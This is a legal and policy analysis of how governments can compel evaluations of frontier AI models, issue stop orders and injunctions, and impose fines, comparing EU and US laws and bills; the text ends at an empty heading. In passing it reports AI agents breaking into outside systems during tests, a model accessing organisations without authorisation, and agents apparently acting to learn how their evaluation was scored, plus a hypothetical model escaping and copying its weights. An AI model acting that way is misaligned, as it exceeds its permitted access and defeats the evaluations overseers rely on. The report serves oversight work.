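# Enforcing AI safety rules: stop orders, injunctions and civil fines

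## What these enforcement tools are and which laws contain them

Governments make AI developers obey safety rules mainly through compulsory evaluations, stop orders, court injunctions and civil fines. They aim these tools mostly at frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, which a few companies build at great cost. The European Union has the widest set of tools in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. California has a narrower law in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In the United States Congress, two bills from July 2026 would let federal departments halt a model.

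### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model begins with a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. During the run, software adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model handles text, code or images well. Several American laws use the size of this computation to decide which models they cover. Of the two federal bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and counts later rounds of training toward the total. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers models trained with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

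Once a model's weights exist, the company's own staff are usually the first to use it. Engineers test the model, have it write software and use it for the company's research. This stage, called internal use, can last for months, and some models never leave it. Deployment follows when the company makes the model available to outsiders. The company may run the model on its own computers and sell access, which it can later cut off, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot control the copies.

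The stage at which a law starts to apply matters to a regulator because some of the danger comes before release. A thief can steal the weights of a finished but unreleased model. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent went rogue during a security test in July 2026 and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A law that applied only from deployment would cover neither case.

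The tools also differ in timing. A fine comes after a breach, so it can deter harm but cannot interrupt it. A stop order can take effect while the harm is still only a risk, but the government is then acting on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the company's chips sit idle and its customers lose a service. Much of the argument over stop orders is about how reliable the forecast has to be.

### Commands and sanctions

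A compulsory evaluation is testing that the law requires a developer to undergo or provide access for. Most government testing of frontier models in the United States has so far been voluntary, so a developer can decline it without breaking the law. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release, and an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for such access.

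A stop order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict the training, internal use or deployment of a model. An order under the FRONTIER Act could cover only particular users, purposes or channels of access, or last only while a specified safeguard is missing.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction applies until the court decides the case, and a temporary restraining order covers the days before the court can hear arguments on one. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court.

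A civil fine, or civil penalty, is money that a company owes for breaking a rule, without any criminal conviction.

Evaluations, stop orders and injunctions set out what a company must do next. A fine alone lets the company carry on as long as it pays, so fines need orders to change what it does. Orders also need fines, because a company could treat an order with no penalty as advice. Both federal bills therefore set the maximum daily fine for defying a stop order at ten times the maximum for most other breaches.

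### Agency orders and court orders

A government department or regulator can issue some orders and fines itself, but for others it must first persuade a judge. If an agency can issue the order itself, the order binds the developer at once, and the developer must sue to have it lifted. If the agency has to ask a court, the developer can carry on until the judge rules, and the government must present its evidence before anything stops. The agency route is faster, but the court route provides an independent check before the order takes effect, when mistakes are easier to correct.

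The two bills differ in which penalties an agency could impose without going to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would personally issue stop orders, which would take effect as soon as the developer received them. The federal Attorney General would have to sue to obtain fines or injunctions. State attorneys general who opt in to receive the developers' reports could also sue over breaches of the reporting and assessment duties, but not over a stop order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, impose the fine itself. It would turn to the Attorney General only for other relief, such as an injunction.

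In the EU, the Commission can order measures and impose fines itself, and a company that objects can challenge them afterwards in the EU courts. In California, by contrast, the attorney general can collect a fine under the state's frontier AI law only by suing for it.

### Why rules need enforcement, and how regulators escalate

A developer that skips safety work immediately saves money and, in a race with competitors, time, while the harm may never happen or may fall on other people. Promises alone do little to change that incentive. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess and manage severe risks from their models. The commitments are voluntary, so a signatory that falls short faces criticism but no legal consequence. California's SB 53 made much the same commitments legally binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework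 and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not.

Regulators with strong powers seldom use the strongest first. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described the usual pattern in 1992 as an enforcement pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with persuasion and warnings, and few reach the penalties and licence withdrawals at the top. Persuasion takes few resources and keeps the company cooperative, and each step produces evidence that can justify the next. The lower steps work largely because the company knows that harsher ones can follow.

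The EU AI Act follows this sequence closely. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may open a structured dialogue with a provider. The Commission can then demand documents and information, and if these do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model. After that, the Commission can call on the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses at any step after the dialogue.

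Escalating step by step can take too long when a model is already causing damage, so both American bills allow faster action. Under one, the Secretary of Commerce would normally have to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger were imminent. The other, the Kill Switch Act, has no warning stage. Its orders must instead be proportionate to the incident, and the department must consider requiring developers to be able to slow a system down or disable a single capability, as well as shut it off.

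### The legal position in December 2026

The table sets the six laws and bills side by side. "Yes" means that the text contains the tool, whoever has to use it.

| Law or bill | Status | Training stop | Deployment stop | Compulsory evaluation | Injunction | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No express power | Yes, by the Commission | Yes, by the AI Office | No; the Commission orders measures itself | Yes, by the Commission |
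| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | No | No; outside assessment optional | No express power for the state | Yes, through a suit |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | No | No; outside assessment optional | Not confirmed | Yes, through a suit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | No | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
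| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | Yes, by Commerce | Yes, by Commerce; also internal use | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, through a suit | Yes, through a suit |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Proposed | No express power | Yes, by Homeland Security after an incident | No testing before release | Yes, through a suit | Yes, by Homeland Security |

No enacted law in the table contains an express power to halt a training run. Only the FRONTIER Act would create one, though its wording leaves some room for dispute. The bill would let the Secretary suspend "development", which on any ordinary reading includes training. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer might argue that a new model is not a frontier model until its training run passes that count.

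The state laws contain no stop powers, but California's legislature did pass an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. This requirement was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS found no such duty in the newer California, New York, Illinois and Michigan texts and concluded that the idea had lost traction. But its analysis ends in June 2026, a month before members of Congress from both parties proposed shutdown powers in two separate bills.

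New York's legislators included a requirement for outside audits in the first version of the RAISE Act but removed it from the final version. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois kept its requirement and, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The Illinois auditor examines whether a company meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, which is different from testing what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act goes further. It would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to retain a licensed independent verification organization. That organization would have access to the company's staff and systems and would judge whether its safeguards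 are adequate.

Illinois also has a registration requirement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a stop power, but a company satisfies it by filing the statement, however dangerous the model may be. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar requirement.

The table does not cover everything a government can do with laws written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the federal government used an export control directive to block access by non-U.S. citizens to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. This was in effect a partial deployment stop, imposed without an AI safety statute. The FRONTIER Act would prevent some such uses of other laws by making its emergency orders the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict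 a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

### How far the two federal bills have got

Members of the House introduced both bills on 23 July 2026, and neither has become law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models and pushed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, 2026,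 *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The main foreseeable obstacle is the bill's effect on the states. As introduced, it would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets, so passing the bill in that form could undercut the laws in three rows of the table. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal rules and override only weaker ones. No bill text had followed by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

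The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was still in the Homeland Security Committee at that point. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, so the bill will have a sponsor in the leadership of the next House majority. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a separate kill-switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on two other Senate AI bills.

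The most immediate threat to both House bills is the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and start over in committee. Lieu is already drafting another bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also leave states free to set stricter rules.

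## Compulsory evaluations of AI models

Before a regulator can stop a dangerous model, it must learn that the model is dangerous, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Compulsory evaluation is a way to get that evidence. Laws and proposals differ considerably in what they give the evaluator, and even more in what happens if the evaluator finds a problem.

### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to the model itself. Much testing can be done through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. But the model's safeguards are normally switched on when it is used this way. It is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters may screen its inputs and outputs. If the model refuses to help design a pathogen, the evaluator learns only that the safeguards worked that time, not whether the model could have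 helped. Its ability to help matters if a user finds a way round the refusal or someone steals the weights.

Evaluators also want versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are themselves dangerous. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for governments, would require anyone who receives such a version to maintain security that matches the harm a leak could cause.

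The developer's own test results and incident logs matter because they help outside evaluators, who cannot test everything, decide what to test. An evaluator who sees only the published versions of these records cannot tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

Evaluators also need enough time, because a model's score depends partly on their effort. Better prompts, extra software tools and repeated attempts can reveal abilities that a quick test misses, so a rushed evaluation tends to make a model look safer than it is.

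### The European route

In the EU, the European Commission usually starts by requesting information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. It can ask for the technical documentation that the Act already requires providers to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

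The structured dialogue is optional. The AI Office can hold one before it requests information or before it later requests access to the model. In a dialogue before an access request, it can ask about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information from the earlier request is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. The second ground doesn't require an information request first, so the Office could go straight to testing in an urgent case. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the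 member states.

The article mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what this access can include; it entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. If employees can use a version without safeguards, the Commission can presumably ask for that too, although the regulation does not mention such a version. It can set minimum connection speeds, so that a provider cannot formally comply while making large-scale testing impractical.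 It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, a provider could study the test questions and prepare the model for them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It normally selects them through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also use the call to build a standing list of experts. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts between the expert and a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert but has no veto.

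Reported enforcement has so far not gone beyond the first step, requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests concern the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the questioning among current developments.

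Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that its definition of a general-purpose model, printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. An agent that escapes from a company's test environment may be running on such a model. If the narrow reading prevails, the most intrusive evaluation power now in force would not apply to a new model during its first months of internal use.

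### Licensed verifiers and auditors in the United States

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would rely on private evaluators. To be licensed as an independent verification organization, an applicant would have to submit its methods to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A licensed verifier hired by one of the largest developers would be entitled to "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

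The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any weaknesses, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate. The developer would have to send its own report, including that judgment, to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the verifier's report. If new facts overturned an earlier clean finding, the verifier would have seven days to issue a supplement.

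If the verifier determined that a model's failings posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The referral would not itself halt any activity.

The verifier's standard is harder to apply than the timetable. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Two competent verifiers could study the same results and reach opposite conclusions, because a laboratory can measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack but has no comparable way to measure the model's benefits.

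The bill would discipline verifiers mainly through their licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers good reason to record their doubts. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

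The yearly audit in Illinois is more like a financial audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires it for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and any other material the auditor reasonably needs, but the statute does not mention access to the model. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's outcome.

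The audit covers only compliance with the statute, so a company with a weak safety framework could pass it. The state may also see less than the auditor, because the developer may redact the report even when the attorney general asks for it. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar yearly compliance audit for a wider group of developers, in addition to the verifiers' work, and would give those auditors access to staff and systems.

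### Participation as a condition of release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Some tests would take place in classified conditions, with teams as skilled as serious attackers. Developers would have to hand over source code, training data and weights on request, and those that did not take part in the programme could not deploy their systems.

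This is a strong incentive to cooperate, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that supplied everything and received an alarming report could still release its model without breaking this law. The bar applies only to deployment, so it would not affect internal use. The programme is largely meant to inform Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the options it must develop include nationalisation.

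The executive order of June 2026 is far milder. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may volunteer access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before public release. The National Security Agency's director decides which models are covered, based only on their hacking abilities. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It does require agencies to build a classified testing process, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the scheme could still become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

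On the day the president signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

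Khan (2026), whose critique *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* has the same title as the plan, identifies the deadline as the plan's central weakness, because the duty binds least when the evaluator is most overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. OpenAI is right to worry that an underfunded agency with no deadline could hold up a harmless model indefinitely, but an extension with a fixed end would also address that concern, with less risk. The ban on blocking is harder to fix. Publicity may embarrass a developer into delay, and later lawsuits may cost it money, but neither prevents the first catastrophe.

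Anthropic's framework would have an independent evaluator publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models are. One enforcement option would let an agency act against a developer solely because the evaluator had too little time or access. Some versions would have the agency seek the remedy in court.

| Law or proposal | Access to the model | Records | Time |
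|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From an API up to weights and employee-level access | Anything needed to assess compliance | Commission sets the deadline for access |
| FRONTIER Act | "Systems", on request; weights and reduced safeguards not mentioned | Unredacted | Continuous, with reports at least every six months |
| Illinois law | Not mentioned | Unredacted, subject to security rules | Yearly audit |
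| Risk Evaluation Act | Code and weights on request | Training data and design details | No fixed period |
| June 2026 executive order | Whatever the developer agrees to | Not specified | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Not specified | Not specified | Statutory deadline, then release |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer's most capable models | Unredacted risk report and system cards | Too little time counts as a violation |

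### Inspection without a warrant

American developers could challenge a compulsory evaluation under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. But in New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard, reasoning that the owner of a closely regulated business can expect inspections. The Court allowed warrantless inspections of such businesses only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the trade, the regulatory scheme requires inspections without a warrant, and the statute limits inspectors' discretion about as well as a warrant would.

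City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) kept that exception narrow. Los Angeles let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. The Court struck the rule down because the owner could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. It also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, and said it had put only four industries in that class: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

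Frontier AI might become the fifth such industry. The Court reasoned in Patel that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and the government would argue that a model that can help build weapons does pose one. It could also cite Donovan v. Dewey (1981), a mining case in which the Court declined to require a long history of regulation and mentioned nuclear power as a young industry that might need surprise inspections. Developers would answer that the rules specific to their industry are barely a year old and mostly require paperwork. They probably have the better argument for now.

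But the government may not need the exception. Surprise matters when inspecting a junkyard because stolen parts can disappear overnight. Testing a model takes weeks and requires the company's cooperation, so a written demand that the developer can contest before complying will usually be enough, and Patel allows such demands. Hiring private evaluators would not avoid the Fourth Amendment issue. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, and a private verifier with statutory rights of access seems to be in a similar position.

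The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to what Patel requires, since the Attorney General would have to sue a developer that refused access. But penalties could build up daily while the developer waited for a judge. A court might find the right to object meaningless if using it were very expensive, and Congress could fix this by pausing the penalties during a good-faith challenge. The Risk Evaluation Act is more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it combines daily fines with a bar on deployment and provides no procedure for contesting a demand.

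### Trade secrets in government hands

Weights, code and training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) established that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to register its pesticides. Whether disclosing the data was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted it. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for later data, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in exchange for registration.

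A government lawyer would describe AI evaluation as the same bargain, in which the developer submits its secrets and may then sell its model. Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) weakens this argument, because the Court held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit for which a grower can be made to give up property. It is an open question whether releasing a frontier model is more like selling raisins or selling pesticide, though the danger to third parties favours the pesticide comparison.

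Even a good claim under Monsanto would rarely halt an evaluation, because the usual remedy is compensation afterwards. That compensation could be enormous if an agency leaked the weights of a leading model. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests and require secure handling of trade secrets. These promises would make a leak less likely, but they would also strengthen the developer's claim if one occurred. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the government collect model weights and contains no confidentiality clause. Evaluating a model on the developer's own computers carries the least risk, because the agency never holds a copy of the weights.

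### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts are lenient about some commercial disclosures. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the state can require advertisers to include factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Other speech requirements may face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

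Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit suggest how courts might treat mandatory AI reports. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. In X Corp. v. Bonta, it ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court reasoned that the reports would have forced the companies to take positions on contested subjects. In NetChoice v. Bonta, it objected to a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content, even though the reports went to the state, not the public. But it said a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

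A test of whether a model can break into a computer network fits that remark well. Developers could reply that a model's answers are speech, so a duty to report dangerous answers is a duty to report on disfavoured content. That argument is more plausible for a model that explains how to make a toxin than for an agent that carries out an attack. A duty to publish an overall opinion on whether a model's risks are acceptable is easier to challenge than a duty to report scores, because reasonable experts disagree about what is acceptable. OpenAI's plan would make a developer publish its response to the government's findings, which goes part of the way toward compelling an opinion. A duty to let someone else test the model requires no statement from the developer.

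Voluntary testing carries the least legal risk because a company that consents has few grounds for a challenge, but the company can withdraw its consent. The government also has considerable freedom to set conditions on what it buys. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier models that have had no recognised safety evaluation, and a company that dislikes this condition can forgo the sale. The most defensible form of compulsory testing is a written, limited demand for tests on the developer's own systems. The developer would have a chance to object before penalties begin, and factual results would go confidentially to the agency. This design requires no surprise search, transfer of model weights or published opinion. Congress would give up some public scrutiny, however, because outsiders could not check the agency's conclusions against the full results.

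### Too few evaluators, and who pays them

Few people can test a frontier model well, and the companies under examination want to hire them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The article cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain to expand the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. In the United States, Khan puts the funding implied by an early House draft at roughly $100 million a year. Expert salaries and secure computing facilities for classified work are harder to fund than the tests themselves, which are comparatively cheap to run.

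Strict independence rules shrink the pool of evaluators further, because many specialists gained their expertise at a frontier developer or have recently worked for one under contract. Under the EU regulation, the Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an evaluator. This is probably the only workable rule for now. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is about a workshop the AI Office held on this question.

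Evaluators also have a financial reason to be lenient if they want another contract, because developers choose their own evaluators in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer unhappy with its evaluator can still hire a different one the following year. Licensing would remove the worst evaluators, but developers could still pick the most lenient of the rest. Anthropic, which calls this "evaluator shopping", suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, perhaps with money from a common industry fund. Random assignment addresses the problem most directly, but it requires several good evaluators to choose from.

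Khan questions whether a private market is necessary. Licensed assessors are useful when there are too many companies for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators would not depend on the developers for fees and could work more easily with classified information about weapons. They would still need cooling-off rules, since many would come from the developers and might hope to return. With so few companies, direct government testing looks like the better starting point, with private evaluators added as the number of models grows.

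More staff and better rules would not settle whether a test result predicts what a model does in ordinary use, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. Recent evidence suggests that models pay attention to how evaluators score them. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have acted mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

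## How an emergency order to stop training or use would work

An evaluator who discovers an urgent danger can only report it; stopping the model requires an emergency order. The two House bills differ on when the government could issue such an order and how long it would last. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a preliminary judgment, but the order would expire within weeks unless the Secretary then made a full finding. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue an order with no end date, but only after an incident.

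### The provisional order

In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, every stop begins with a provisional order. To issue one, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order requires a full written finding of that risk, and the Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order covering much the same activity is in effect.

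The bill lets the Secretary act on information from any source, such as a verifier's referral, a developer's incident report or a tip from an intelligence agency. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would license and oversee the verifiers, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. This prevents a deadlock in an emergency, but it also lets the Secretary stop a model against the advice of the department's own specialists. Section 8 never obliges the Secretary to issue an order, so the Secretary could also leave a model running that those specialists consider dangerous.

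Suppose a company's engineers use an unreleased model for research, and the model has twice escaped its test environment and broken into outside computers. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally notify the company and let it respond and "cure" (fix) the problem. The bill sets no minimum period for this, so the company could get a month or only an afternoon. If it can move the model to isolated machines overnight, a day's notice might make the order unnecessary.

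If the model is copying its weights to outside servers, a day's notice could be too long. The Secretary may then skip the notice, but must include with the order a written explanation of why the danger leaves no time for it. The company still gets a chance to fix the problem, but only after the order takes effect. It can do little about a poor explanation in the first weeks, because the bill bars courts from hearing most challenges to a provisional order until there is a final order.

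### Contents and reach of the order

An emergency order, whether provisional or final, must name the developer and the models and describe the dangerous activity "with reasonable particularity". It must also give the Secretary's reasons, the restrictions, a timetable for compliance and the conditions for lifting the order. If some corrective action by the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe that action, but the Secretary may stop a model even when nobody knows of a fix. In the example above, the order could ban internal use, except on machines with no outside connection, until outside testers confirm that the containment works.

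The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It binds the developer, its affiliates and any company that takes over their business. It also binds anyone else who knows of the order and helps the developer continue the banned activity. Developers often train models on other companies' computers, so a cloud company that knew of a training stop and kept the run going could face daily penalties itself. The department would have good reason to send copies of the order to the data centres involved, because a company that had never heard of it would not face those penalties.

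Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers any model made by changing the named model's weights, for instance by further training, by compressing it or by merging it with another model. It also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. These rules prevent a developer from avoiding the order by slightly changing the model or by training another model on its answers, a common technique called distillation.

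It is unclear which later models the rule covers. The bill does not define "substantial part", and developers commonly mix text from older models into the training data for new ones. The rule applies to models developed after the developer receives the order, but this might not exclude a model whose training has already begun. A model can also help build its successor by writing the training software, even if the successor never trains on its outputs. To prevent that, the Secretary would have to restrict the first model's internal use.

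Published weights would leave a larger gap in the order's coverage. The order would apply to modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer and anyone connected to or working with the developer. An outsider who had already downloaded the weights could keep running and modifying them without violating the order.

### The hearing and the 45-day limit

A developer has ten days after receiving a provisional order to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but under the bill the Secretary makes the decision, so the official who issued the order also decides the challenge to it.

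The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The hearing provisions contain no exception for classified material, so if the case rested on intelligence reports, the Secretary might have to either show them to the developer or issue the order without relying on them.

A provisional order ends 45 days after the developer receives it, seven days after the hearing decision, or when a final order replaces it, whichever comes first. Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only the 45-day limit in its summary, but a developer that applies within the first week brings the end date forward, provided the Secretary decides on time. The table assumes that a version of the bill has become law and that the Secretary serves an order on 1 June 2027 (day 0).

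| Step | Developer applies on day 1 | Developer applies on day 10 | Developer does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress receives a copy, at the latest | Day 3 (4 June) | Day 3 (4 June) | Day 3 (4 June) |
| Hearing decision due | Day 31 (2 July) | Day 40 (11 July) | No hearing |
| Secretary may issue a final order | From the decision | From the decision | From day 11 (12 June) |
| Provisional order lapses, at the latest | Day 38 (9 July) | Day 45 (16 July) | Day 45 (16 July) |
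| First final order lapses, at the latest | Day 128 (7 October) | Day 135 (14 October) | Day 135 (14 October) |

If the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the developer that applies on day 10 gets a decision on day 40. Seven days after that would be day 47, so the 45-day limit applies first and only five days remain to issue a final order.

If the government missed that window, the provisional order would lapse, and the Secretary could not issue a final order without one. The Secretary also could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different. This stops a department from issuing one 45-day order after another on thin evidence, but it also means that a dangerous model could go back into use because officials finished their paperwork late. To avoid this, they would probably draft the full finding before the hearing ended,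 which would make it harder for the developer to believe that the hearing could change their minds.

A developer that wants to reach a court quickly might do better not to apply for a hearing. Courts can review the Secretary's evidence only after a final order, and without an application the Secretary can issue one from day 11. But the Secretary could also wait until day 45, and the developer would then have given up its hearing without reaching a court quickly.

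The bill does not expressly end the provisional order on the day a developer wins its hearing, so the order could in principle run for another seven days. The developer's best argument for ending it sooner would be that the Secretary has a separate duty to lift an order when the risk is no longer imminent.

### Final orders, renewal and lifting an order

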